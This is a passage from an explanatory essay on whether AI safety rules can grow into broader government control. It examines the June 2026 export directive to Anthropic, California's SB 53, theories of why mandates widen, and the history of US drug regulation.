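# Regulatory scope creep in AI: can safety rules grow into government control over research, design and deployment?

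## What is regulatory scope creep, and how can it be recognised?

Regulatory scope creep occurs when a public body uses its powers for purposes, subjects or degrees of control beyond those lawmakers stated when granting the powers. In AI policy, the worry is that rules meant to prevent serious harm could give governments a general say over what developers research, how they build their models and who may use them. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which set up a voluntary security review for the most capable models and disclaimed any authority for mandatory licensing. Ten days later Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the US government had ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its Claude models,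 and that it was disabling both for everyone.

Critics of AI regulation often state the worry as a claim about motives. *Misalignment by design*, an essay from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, includes the heading "Control, not regulation, is sought". In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management in the name of safety or security, though he is mainly arguing against public ownership of AI companies. Motives are hard for outsiders to establish. It is easier to check whether a power has expanded beyond its stated purpose, because the purpose is usually in a dated text and the later use generally leaves a record.

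In April 2004, a minister told the UK Parliament (2004) that the government's Better Regulation Task Force was studying "regulatory creep", meaning regulation, or compliance with it, that goes "beyond the original source of authority or intention". The definition includes cases where companies widen a rule themselves. Amble (2004), in *Regulation*, reported that the task force blamed over-zealous interpretation by regulators and industry bodies, as well as enforcement that frightened firms into doing more than they had to.

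"Function creep" is a related term for what happens when databases and other technologies outgrow their original purpose. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. Koops also treats "creep" as a pejorative that people use to call for debate about a change that had looked like more of the same. Regulatory creep, however, can also be obvious, as it was with the June 2026 order to Anthropic.

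### Statutes, rules, guidance and orders

A mandate is the task and powers that a law or order gives to a public body. The kind of document that grants a mandate strongly affects how easily officials can widen it.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and only the legislature can amend it. A rule, also called a regulation in the US, is a binding text that an agency writes under a power the statute gives it, usually after publishing a draft and taking comments. Guidance is an agency's account of how it reads the law. Unlike a rule, it does not bind the public, and the agency can change it fairly freely, but companies plan around it. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It cannot give them powers that the Constitution and Congress have not provided, and the June order has the usual clause requiring agencies to act "consistent with applicable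 law".

US export control has several of these layers. The statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the rules are the Export Administration Regulations, and the guidance includes published advisory opinions on what counts as an export. Below these is a little-known instrument, a letter to a single company, which is the form the order to Anthropic took. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department can privately tell a firm that it needs a licence for certain exports, and has done so fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

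Some arrangements fit none of these categories. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had agreed under a White House accord to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. An accord like this needs no vote, and there may be no statute to compare with what officials later ask for.

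A legislature delegates power when it lets an agency fill in or change the details of a law. In 2025, California's legislators amended SB 53, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models, to remove the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). Instead, the state's Department of Technology sends the Legislature recommendations each year. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a new state office update the definition of a covered model from 2027, under amendments the same committee proposed, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Both bills allowed for changes in technology, but only SB 1047 would have let an office expand its own remit without a vote by the Legislature.

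### What a rule can reach

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write code, answer medical questions and draft letters. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, and they have tried at least two. SB 53 counts a model if its developer used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it, including later fine-tuning (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). Under the June 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count after a classified assessment of their cyber capabilities.

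Anyone can see where a compute threshold is set, but it may miss the models it is meant to cover. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. A classified benchmark can track capability more closely, but outsiders cannot see where its threshold is set, so they cannot tell whether officials have moved it.

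Research, design and deployment are stages in the life of such a model. Research means trying out training methods and running experiments, often on models that will never be released. Design covers the choices that shape a particular model, such as its training data, the behaviour its developers reward and the requests it refuses. Deployment is release to other people. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, excluding access mainly for developing or evaluating the model.

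Research, design and deployment overlap. Developers can use a capable model internally before releasing it, so SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Conditions on deployment also affect design. If a company cannot release a model without a certain safeguard, its engineers will design for that safeguard from the start.

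What a rule applies to therefore matters as much as how strict it is. Ball (2025) describes a key debate in frontier AI policy as whether to regulate models or their uses, and advocates of regulating uses argue that this leaves developers free to experiment. The EU's AI Act draws a related distinction between models and systems. A model is at its core a set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), while a system puts the model to some use. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* calls this distinction somewhat artificial. Duties on models come closer to regulating research than duties on uses do, so their drafters have more need to state where the duties stop.

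### Five degrees of influence

Governments can hold more or less power over the same activity. From weakest to strongest, the degrees are:

1. Reporting. The developer must tell officials something. SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services.
2. Testing. Officials examine the model. In May 2026, according to the consultancy EY, several leading developers agreed to give pre-release access to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models.
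3. Conditions on access. Officials limit who may use the model. On 26 June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, Commerce let "certain trusted partners" use one of the two Anthropic models.
4. Prior approval. Nothing happens until the government agrees. The letter of 12 June required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model.
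5. Direction of content or research. Officials decide what a model should say or what a laboratory should study. A July 2025 executive order told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of ideological neutrality, a mild case because it governs only government purchases.

The order reflects how much of the decision passes to the government, not the burden of complying. Having to report every experiment could burden a small laboratory more than needing approval for one rare kind of release.

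The degree of government control on paper can also differ from the degree in practice. Voluntary testing amounts to prior approval if no company dares to release a model before the testers are satisfied. Critics call this de facto licensing, and Conner (2026) applies the term in *The Many Open Questions* to the review framework that followed the June order.

### A three-part test

Anyone alleging scope creep needs to identify the purpose and limits stated at the start, a later use that exceeds them, and how officials moved from one to the other.

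The starting point for recognising scope creep is the rule's text, including its purpose clause, definitions and any disclaimers. A disclaimer can be narrower than it first appears. The one in the June order begins "Nothing in this section", so it covers little beyond the voluntary review, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies hold under other laws. Creep is harder to identify when the stated purpose is vague. An agency with a mandate to "promote safe AI" could hardly exceed it, so a finding of "no creep" would be little reassurance.

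A regulatory power can grow beyond its original use in its purpose, in whom it covers or in how much control it gives officials. For example, officials might use a power over hacking risks to change a chatbot's political answers, apply duties meant for the largest developers to a university group, or start approving releases under a scheme set up only to collect reports.

Regulatory scope can expand in three main ways. The legislature may pass a new statute. Officials may reinterpret the old one as giving them an authority that nobody had used before. Or they may use a separate power to support the first, as when a company accepts a "voluntary" request because the same government controls its exports or contracts. An agency that changes a threshold under delegated power is an intermediate case. The legislature agreed in advance to some changes, so this is creep only if the change goes beyond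 the purpose of the delegation.

The June letter can be classified differently depending on the starting point. Compared with the executive order, it used a separate power and moved the government from voluntary testing to prior approval in ten days. Compared with export control law, it looks more like reinterpretation. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website, had consistently treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. The purpose had not obviously changed, though. Export controls exist to protect national security, and the firm grants that the government's concern about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis. The case for calling the letter scope creep is therefore fairly strong on subject and degree but weak on purpose. Commerce withdrew the requirement on 30 June, as Cybersecurity News'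 *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported, but the withdrawal does not settle whether Commerce's reading of the law was sound.

Even Anthropic, the company affected, objected to the process more than to the power. It wrote that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

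### Creep and its neighbours

A legislated extension is a widening of regulatory power that a legislature openly votes for. The Remote Access Security Act, which was pending in Congress at the time of the June letter, would authorise Commerce to regulate remote access to controlled items. If Congress passes it, Commerce will hold by statute much the same power it assumed by letter. The control over companies might be identical, but members of Congress will have had to defend the change in public, and they could have refused it or attached limits. Someone who fears government control of AI may reasonably worry about both routes, particularly if a first law makes a second easier to pass. The two routes still call for different remedies, because tighter drafting can restrain an agency but cannot bind a future legislature.

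Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it regulates. This can happen without scope creep. For example, an office could stay within its mandate and set a safety test that only the three richest developers can afford to pass. Capture can also lead to creep if those developers then press the office to extend its rules to their smaller rivals, but each has to be shown separately.

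Scope creep is also different from regulation that was bad from the start. The burden of a reporting duty may outweigh its benefits from the first day, even if every official acts as the legislature intended. In that case, the problem is the original decision, and the objection would hold even if the mandate never grew.

Growth in scope also does not show that the original decision was wrong. California's SB 53, for example, instructs the Department of Technology to recommend updates so that "frontier model" applies to models at the frontier of AI development. If Kaplan's disclosure is right, the law's 10^26 compute threshold already excludes some of them. The Legislature also found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The department's first recommendations are due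 by 1 January 2027. If legislators respond by lowering the threshold, the law will cover more models and be closer to what they said they wanted in 2025.

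## Why do mandates tend to widen?

Economists, lawyers and political scientists have proposed many reasons why the powers of public bodies grow, and six come up repeatedly in arguments about AI. Most of the six come from work on wars, welfare benefits or gun control, so some fit technical safety rules better than others.

### Vague standards and delegated power

A legislature that does not fully understand what it is regulating often writes a loose standard, such as "reasonable care", and leaves an agency to work out the details. When a problem later arises near the edge of the agency's remit, amending the statute could take years and might fail, but the agency can reinterpret it on its own. Officials adopt the new reading, and their successors treat it as the ordinary meaning.

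Political scientists call this conversion, the redirection of an existing institution to new purposes. Hacker (2004) argues in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* that conversion is easier when a policy delegates its administration or has no clear overall aims. He contrasts US public pensions, whose formulas set almost every payment in advance, with tax breaks for workplace benefits, which let employers decide who gets what. Conversion is also more attractive when formal change is hard, because people who can easily pass a new law have little reason to stretch an old one.

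The theory therefore predicts that agencies will reinterpret a statute most when its wording is loose and the legislature is deadlocked. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic fits this fairly well. In it, Commerce asserted control over remote access to a model while a bill that would have granted such control was still pending in Congress.

People can reinterpret a rule in good faith. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) describes judges who extend a vague rule a little in an honest attempt to apply it, then describe it, even to themselves, as having always been that broad.

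Vagueness explains how a mandate could widen without a vote, but not why officials would want to widen it, since they can also use their discretion to narrow it. Most of Hacker's own examples are of policies that shrank because employers used their freedom to cut benefits. An agency that dislikes its task can likewise use a vague standard to do almost nothing.

### Crises that leave something behind

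The economic historian Robert Higgs offered one explanation, the ratchet effect, in which powers gained in a crisis recede only partly when it ends. He set it out in *Crisis, bigger government, and ideological change* (1985) and in his book *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). In his account, government grows at its usual rate, expands suddenly in an emergency, stays large for a while and then shrinks, but not all the way back to its earlier growth path.

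Higgs explains the expansion and the incomplete retreat separately. In an emergency, the public wants quick action and tolerates less debate, so officials have more freedom to follow their own preferences. They also have a reason to give orders instead of spending money, because citizens can see what a policy costs when they are taxed for it. For example, a government can hide part of the cost of an army by drafting soldiers instead of openly raising the money to pay market wages.

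When the crisis ends, some of the new agencies and legal precedents survive, but Higgs puts more weight on what people have learned from living under the controls. They have found that the worst warnings were exaggerated, and they now know that the government can use powers that once seemed extraordinary. Some of them have also built careers on the new arrangements.

Critics have mostly tested the theory on spending. The economist Tyler Cowen pointed out that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still ended up with one of the largest governments in the developed world. Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2014), replied that Sweden went through the crisis even though it didn't fight, and that government's share of national output rose by 25 percentage points there during the Second World War, compared with 35 in the United States. Cowen answered that the spike had not moved Sweden off its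 long-run trend, and Caplan responded that the trend had changed in the 1930s.

Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, examined US data from 1800 onward and found four apparent ratchets, at the Civil War, the two world wars and the Great Depression. After he allowed for war-related spending and for the fact that each year's figure tends to resemble the last, only the First World War and the Depression stood out. Both occurred near the time of a general change in the growth rate of spending early in the twentieth century, which may have had other causes.

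Higgs thinks these tests measure the wrong thing. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, he argues that the important legacies are institutional and ideological. His example is the Americans who left wartime government service with contacts and a taste for power that shaped foreign policy for decades. This is a reasonable reply, and it matters here because scope creep concerns authority more than budgets. But it also makes the theory much harder to refute, because no annual data measure things like a taste for power.

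Legal claims are easier to check than beliefs. If AI policy works like a ratchet, officials will withdraw an emergency order but keep the legal interpretation that supported it, which they can use again in the next emergency.

### Uneven blame

An official who allows a dangerous product may face hearings, headlines and identifiable victims, while the people harmed when a useful product is blocked seldom learn that it would have helped them. A cautious official therefore asks for more evidence than the risk justifies, then for new kinds of evidence, and eventually for authority over related activities that might also go wrong.

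Drug approval is the usual example. Alexander Schmidt, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, said in 1974 that he could not find a single case of a congressional committee investigating the agency's failure to approve a drug, although committees had often held hearings to criticise its approvals.

If this explanation is right, requirements will tighten quickly after a visible failure and loosen slowly, if at all. In AI, the imbalance should be greatest for rules that apply before release, because nobody outside the laboratory misses a model that never came out. Customers do notice when a model they already use disappears, as Anthropic's did in June 2026, and the company then has a strong reason to complain on their behalf.

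However, regulators can also be blamed for delay. In the late 1980s AIDS activists publicly blamed the Food and Drug Administration for deaths during its reviews, and the agency sped up access to some drugs. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's point that political salience can lead regulators to overreact in some areas and neglect others. AI developers are also richer and better organised than most patients, so officials who delay them can expect complaints.

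Uneven blame also explains why regulators are strict better than it explains why their mandates widen. Each addition to an agency's remit is another thing it can be blamed for, so an official who mainly wants to avoid blame might prefer to leave a new risk to somebody else.

### Agencies that want larger budgets

William Niskanen, an economist who had worked in the US Defense Department, proposed a more direct motive for officials in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (Weimer, 2013) summarises his model, in which the head of an agency wants the largest possible budget and negotiates with a legislature that pays a lump sum for the agency's output. Miller and Moe (1983) describe the agency's advantage as an effective monopoly over knowledge of what the work really costs.

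Suppose, for example, that a legislature values *Q* safety inspections at 100*Q* − *Q*² dollars, so each extra inspection is worth a little less than the one before, and that every inspection costs $60. The best number is 20, because the twentieth inspection is worth about what it costs. Those 20 inspections are worth $1,600 and cost $1,200, for a net benefit of $400.

The agency can instead offer 40 inspections for $2,400. The legislature values them at exactly that much, so it has no reason to refuse if the only alternative is no inspections. The agency doubles in size, and the net benefit falls to zero. Every dollar pays for an inspection, but half of the inspections cost more than they are worth.

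The evidence that officials try to maximise their budgets is rather poor. McGuire (1981), in *Budget-maximizing governmental agencies*, drew predictions from this theory about the demand for public services and for public-sector labour, and found that existing research supported neither set. Dolan (2002), in *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?*, found that senior US federal executives wanted less spending than the public did in most broad categories, even on matters their own departments handled. Executives may not act on these stated preferences in budget negotiations, but the result casts some doubt on a theory that assumes officials want larger budgets.

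Niskanen revised his model in 1975 to assume that civil servants pursue perks and an easier working life as well as output, because they cannot keep the money they save. According to Weimer, Niskanen accepted in 1991 that some officials are zealots for the work itself, and said that he had been a zealot for efficiency.

Niskanen's model also does not fully explain scope creep. It predicts that an agency will want to carry out more inspections, but not that it will start inspecting something else. That requires the further assumption that the agency is running out of its original work, so that a new task is the easiest way to defend its budget. The zealot may be more useful for explaining AI testing bodies, because people who join them out of worry about AI could push for broader testing even with nothing to gain personally.

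### Moral advocates, interested firms and capture

Pressure to widen a mandate can also come from outside the agency. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle named one common alliance "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The groups did not need to meet, because each had its own reason to support the laws. Baptists backed them on moral grounds, which politicians could cite in public. Bootleggers made money when their legal competitors had to close for the day, so they wanted the laws to stay in place.

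George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that regulation often serves the regulated industry. As Carvão and colleagues summarise his reasoning, a few firms with a lot at stake will work harder to influence a rule than millions of consumers who each have a little at stake. Firms can gain this influence without corruption, because regulators depend on the industry's expertise and often move between public and private jobs.

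Large firms that have already paid the fixed costs of complying with a rule may support extending it to smaller rivals, because the extension costs them little and may cost the rivals a great deal. Advocates who sincerely fear the product support the extension too. In AI, a leading developer with a large safety department might favour requiring start-ups or developers who publish their model weights to follow its own procedures, and safety groups might agree for their own reasons.

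But the same firms may find it more profitable to ask for exemptions, and in that case Stigler's theory predicts a narrow or weak mandate. Industry can also lose, as it did when Congress deregulated American trucking in 1980 over the opposition of established trucking companies that had benefited from the old rules. Applying the theory to AI therefore requires identifying which firms would gain from a wider rule and checking whether they are asking for it. Even if they are, that is not evidence against the safety argument for the rule, because some rules that profit incumbents also prevent harm.

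### When a first step makes a second more likely

Eugene Volokh, a law professor, starts with someone who likes a modest policy but fears that it will lead other people to adopt a stronger one. He argues that "slippery slope" is only a metaphor, and that the useful question is how the modest policy would make the stronger one more likely.

The clearest mechanism he describes is a fall in costs. Suppose a city is considering street cameras. 20% of voters oppose them, 20% want them only if the police soon erase the recordings and do not use face recognition, and 60% would like permanent archives and face recognition. But 30% of the voters who favour some kind of camera think the equipment is too expensive.

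A city's voters reject a proposal for full surveillance, with 42% in favor, then approve simple cameras with 56%. Once the city has paid for the cameras, expense is no longer an objection, and face recognition passes with 60% even though nobody's opinion of surveillance has changed. The voters who wanted only simple cameras, and whose votes were needed to get them, now have the outcome they most wanted to avoid.

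Volokh describes several other ways mandates can widen. Voters who were lukewarm about a rule may support harsher enforcement because they dislike seeing people flout it. A new agency's employees and beneficiaries have a stake in its growth, a point that resembles Niskanen's account. A victory can make a movement look powerful and make legislators less willing to oppose its next proposal. He adds in *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, that people may infer from a rule's existence that the reasons for it are probably sound, and then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons.

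Some slippery slopes lead towards less regulation. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, the US Supreme Court once came within one vote of eliminating the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because judges found the test for obscenity hard to apply.

The theory also implies that slippage is unlikely under some conditions. Suppose 30% of voters want no cameras, 40% want simple cameras and 30% want full surveillance, and everyone at either extreme prefers the middle option to the opposite extreme. The middle group can vote with one side to install cameras and with the other to block face recognition. Slippage requires some voters who would rather have either extreme than the compromise, or voters whose views change once the compromise is law.

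Volokh therefore advises supporters of a modest measure to ask how many opponents of a stronger one would come to support it once the modest one passed, and what information, tools, experience and legal power the modest one would give the government. Pre-release testing of AI models gives officials at least information, tools and experience. Requiring approval before release would be much cheaper if a public body already had trained staff, working tests and regular access to the models, though legislators might still not want to require it.

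Volokh offers little evidence of how often any of this happens. He says that the analysis "cries out for empirical research", which is hard to do, and he did not look closely at agencies. He quotes a health official in Princeton, New Jersey, who said in 1993 that there was no slippery slope from restricting cigarette machines to a total ban on smoking in public places. In 2000 the official's commission banned smoking in restaurants and taverns. But attitudes to smoking were changing across the country, and the ban might have come without the earlier rule. Volokh also grants that blocking a modest measure can make a stronger one more likely, if the public becomes angry that nothing has been done.

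### Policy drift

Mandates do not always grow, though theories of growth alone may suggest that they do. Hacker's work on policy drift describes how a rule's effect can change because the world changes and the rule does not. Drift can extend a rule's reach as well as shrink it, but in the standard example the effect shrinks. A minimum wage that is not indexed to inflation buys less each year, although nobody has voted to cut it.

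People who benefit from drift can often sustain it just by blocking amendments. In 1974 Congress passed a law on workplace benefits with a little-noticed clause exempting employers' self-funded health plans from state regulation. As Hacker recounts, companies rushed to set up such plans. They then only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which was far easier than persuading it to deregulate health insurance.

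Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, expect drift where politics is polarised, many actors can veto a change and the law has no provision for automatic updating. Conversion is also most attractive when the legislature is stuck. Which of the two happens then depends largely on how the law is worded, because a loose rule is open to reinterpretation (conversion) while a tight one goes out of date (drift). Lawmakers who guard against one make the other more likely.

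Drift is a serious possibility in AI because the technology changes quickly. SB 53's compute threshold is a tight rule, but by Kaplan's account it began to miss some frontier models within about a year of the law's passage. If progress had depended more on larger training runs, the same threshold would have covered more developers each year. Galvin and Hacker count US disability insurance among the programmes that expanded through drift.

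Drift can also lead to later growth. When a rule loses its effect, the people it was meant to protect look for remedies, often from a body that their opponents do not control. If Congress will not act, for example, they may go to a state legislature or the White House. These workarounds add new powers while the outdated rule stays in place. An observer who counted only the new powers would see steady government expansion and miss the protection that had been lost.

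### Does regulating models make creep more likely?

In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, a 2024 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that regulators of AI models are especially exposed to political demands. He was writing about SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed, but he meant the argument to apply to any regulator that oversees models rather than how people use them. He assumed that over ten or twenty years AI will threaten the income of well-connected groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that these groups, or politicians who depend on them, will put pressure on regulators.

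Ball then imagines working at the Frontier Model Division, the office the bill would have created to guard against catastrophic risks. Few catastrophes threaten, so the staff have little to do beyond filing safety certificates from developers. Meanwhile, parents begin to teach their children at home with the same general-purpose AI models that the office oversees. Public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions become alarmed.

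Legislators ask the office whether the models are biased, whether they follow the state curriculum and what happens when a child asks how to make a bomb. The office has no authority over these matters, but it has the developer's safety certificates, so its staff reread them and begin to doubt whether the developer has given "reasonable assurance" of safety. They send a stern letter, then perhaps issue a subpoena or file a lawsuit. At the next session, legislators reward the office with more staff and wider powers.

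The story depends mostly on vague standards and delegation. Without a vague phrase such as "reasonable assurance", the staff would have no legal way to turn a complaint about schooling into a question about catastrophic risk. Ball also noted that the office could have lowered the computing threshold for fine-tuned models (existing models that a developer has trained further) at will. He saw no reason why it could not set the threshold low enough to cover virtually any model relevant to education or legal services.

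Budget-seeking is part of the motive, but Ball's officials are trying to protect an office that might look useless, a more modest aim than the largest possible budget that Niskanen assumes officials want. The outside pressure resembles Yandle's alliance, with worries about children as the moral case and teachers' jobs as the interest. It is not capture in Stigler's sense, because the teachers' unions are not the regulated industry. Volokh's account applies both to the expertise and paperwork that make the next intervention cheaper and to the legislators' reward to the agency.

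The unions' alarm starts the process, but the office turns to schools because the catastrophes it was set up to prevent have not happened. Uneven blame and the crisis ratchet, at least in Higgs's form, play almost no part.

So Ball's argument depends on four of the six causes working together, and removing the first would weaken it most. SB 53 gives no official the power to move its threshold, so a teachers' union that wanted California to extend the law to educational models would have to persuade the Legislature to pass the extension. Ball would probably still object, but it would happen in public and opponents could vote it down.

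None of the six causes depends on whether a law regulates models or conduct. Ball adds that one general-purpose model may serve schools, law firms and clinics, so an agency with power over the model has some power over all of them, and every threatened profession has a reason to lobby it. This seems right but incomplete. A state education department could restrict AI tutors without regulating any model, and teachers' unions already know how to lobby it. Officials also used general export-control powers in the letter to Anthropic, so governments can gain control over models without first creating a model regulator.

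Ball suspects that a model-based regulator "almost guarantees" that many beneficial uses will be blocked or hindered in the long term. The office he described is hypothetical, so it cannot support so strong a prediction. A reader commented on Ball's essay that without such an agency, politicians would respond to the first AI scandal with new and broader legislation. Volokh makes the same point about the danger of blocking a modest measure. Neither Ball nor the reader had data to settle the question.

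The theories are more useful as guides to what to look for. For each cause, the table lists a sign that would support it and a current AI provision where that sign could appear. The table also includes policy drift for comparison.

| Cause | Observable sign | Where it would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Vague standards and delegation | Officials cover more models although the text is unchanged | The June 2026 order's classified assessment of which models count |
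| Crisis ratchet | Officials withdraw an order but reuse its legal theory | Commerce's licensing letters to individual companies |
| Uneven blame | Testers add requirements after an incident and never drop any | CAISI's pre-release testing agreements |
| Budget-seeking | An office requests staff for risks outside its original task | SB 53's incident reporting to the Office of Emergency Services |
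| Moral advocates, interested firms and capture | Large developers and safety groups both ask the state to cover smaller rivals | The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations under SB 53 |
| Slippery slope | Officials use information from a reporting duty to justify or enforce a stricter rule | SB 53's summaries of risks from internal use |
| Policy drift (opposing account) | Leading models fall outside a rule that nobody has amended | SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations |

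## Which safety mandates have widened, and how?

US drug regulation, ethics review of research on people, and bank reporting under the Bank Secrecy Act each began as a response to a particular harm, and each now covers far more than it did at first. Their legal records show when most of the changes happened and who made them. Because they are well-known examples of growth, they can show how a mandate widens but not how often it happens.

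### Drug regulation

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned companies from selling adulterated or misbranded medicines across state lines, but it did not require them to test a medicine or get permission to sell it. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Pure Food and Drugs*, the law had few specific requirements to make sellers comply, and new technology and adverse court decisions soon made it obsolete.

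Officials had read the ban on misbranding broadly, but in 1911 the Supreme Court decided in *United States v. Johnson* that it covered false statements about what a medicine contained, not false claims about what it could cure. Congress widened the ban the next year by passing the Sherley Amendment to overcome the ruling, according to a chronology from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

By 1933 the FDA wanted a complete rewrite of the Act. In 1937 a company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug dissolved in the poison diethylene glycol. It killed 107 people, many of them children, and the FDA notes that the company had marketed it legally. After these deaths, the FDA got its rewrite, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before they sold it. This was a weak form of prior approval because, according to the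 FDA's history, an application was automatically approved if the agency did not act on it in time.

Two smaller changes began outside Congress. The 1938 Act required adequate directions on labels and let the FDA grant exemptions. The agency soon used that power to create a class of drugs labelled for sale only on prescription, and Congress wrote the class into law in 1951. In 1950, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *How FDA Grew*, an appeals court ruled that a label must name the specific treatment for which the drug is effective. The FDA therefore had some control over ineffective drugs twelve years before Congress required proof of efficacy.

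That requirement came with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings on the industry's practices since 1959, but his proposals might well have failed without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Congress then passed the amendments unanimously. Manufacturers now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they had to wait for the FDA to approve it.

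The amendments were not a good match for the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, the 1938 Act already covered safety, and the FDA had not approved the drug. The Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who concluded that the amendments "would still not have kept thalidomide off the market". Kefauver had developed his proposal for other reasons, but it got the votes to pass because of the crisis.

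Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure how the efficacy rule affected the number of new drugs. In his data, companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He fitted a model to the earlier market and projected it forward to estimate how many they would have introduced under the old law. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a repost from a website critical of the agency, gives the model's prediction as 41 a year. The actual number was 25 lower, or about 60% below the prediction.

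Having fewer new drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were ineffective, so Peltzman used expert evaluations to compare the money patients saved by not buying ineffective drugs with the benefits they lost by not having effective ones. He found that the losses were much larger, and that the net effect was like a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases.

Critics have replied that he blamed the law for the whole gap. Thalidomide would have made companies and doctors more cautious under any law, and the easy discoveries of the 1940s and 1950s may have been running out. Introductions of new drugs also fell in Britain, which did not require proof of efficacy until the early 1970s. A count of new drugs also omits the rule's effect on old ones. The FDA reviewed the drugs it had cleared before 1962, and by 1984 it had judged about 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective.

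A 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" that policymakers gave to studies like Peltzman's. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later reassessment, finds large net benefits from easier entry for generic drugs after 2017 and from the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020. These findings support the general point that delay is harmful, but they do not test the 1962 rule. The rule probably reduced innovation, but by how much is still uncertain.

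The FDA most recently tried to widen its remit by issuing a rule, without going through Congress. The rule covered laboratory-developed tests, which are diagnostic tests that a single laboratory designs and runs itself. Congress gave the agency broad powers over medical devices in 1976, and the FDA came to treat these tests as devices that it could regulate but mostly chose not to. On 6 May 2024 it issued a final rule to phase out that restraint. The phase-out would have taken four years, according to *Federal District Court Vacates FDA's Laboratory Developed Tests Final Rule* (Gonzalez, 2025). Gonzalez's law firm represented some of the plaintiffs who challenged the rule.

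On 31 March 2025, Sean Jordan, a federal judge in Texas, vacated the FDA's entire rule on laboratory developed tests. Ropes & Gray's *District Court Embraces Loper Bright and Overturns FDA Laboratory Developed Test Rule* (2025) explains that he cited *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court decision that ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, and found that the FDA had no authority to regulate the tests as devices. Papagiannopoulos, in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, describes the dispute as one of the most contested in food and drug law for decades.

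By the three-part test, the 1912, 1938 and 1962 changes all went beyond the purpose of the 1906 Act, but they were legislated extensions. The prescription class looks like creep that Congress later approved. The 2024 rule was attempted creep in subject, since the FDA kept the same purpose but tried to regulate new organisations by reinterpreting its existing powers. The agency could fairly answer that it had never given up the power to regulate them, though laboratories had planned for decades on the assumption that it would not use it. Tighter drafting might have prevented the prescription class and the 2024 rule, but it would not have prevented the 1962 efficacy requirement, which had by far the largest measured effect.

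Frontier models resemble drugs in that officials may have to judge a new product before release with little evidence, and a single visible disaster can change the law. But a drug has a stated use, so proof of efficacy has a clear meaning. An agency that demanded the same proof for a general-purpose model would have to choose which uses counted, and would gain the kind of broad influence that Ball warned about. Delay also matters more for frontier models, because a model might no longer be at the frontier after seven months, the average length of an FDA review in the late 1950s.

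### Ethics review of research on people

In July 1972 the American press revealed that the US Public Health Service had spent forty years observing untreated syphilis in several hundred Black men in Alabama. The researchers had misled the men about their illness and not given them penicillin when it became the standard treatment. After hearings on this and other medical abuses, Congress passed the National Research Act in July 1974.

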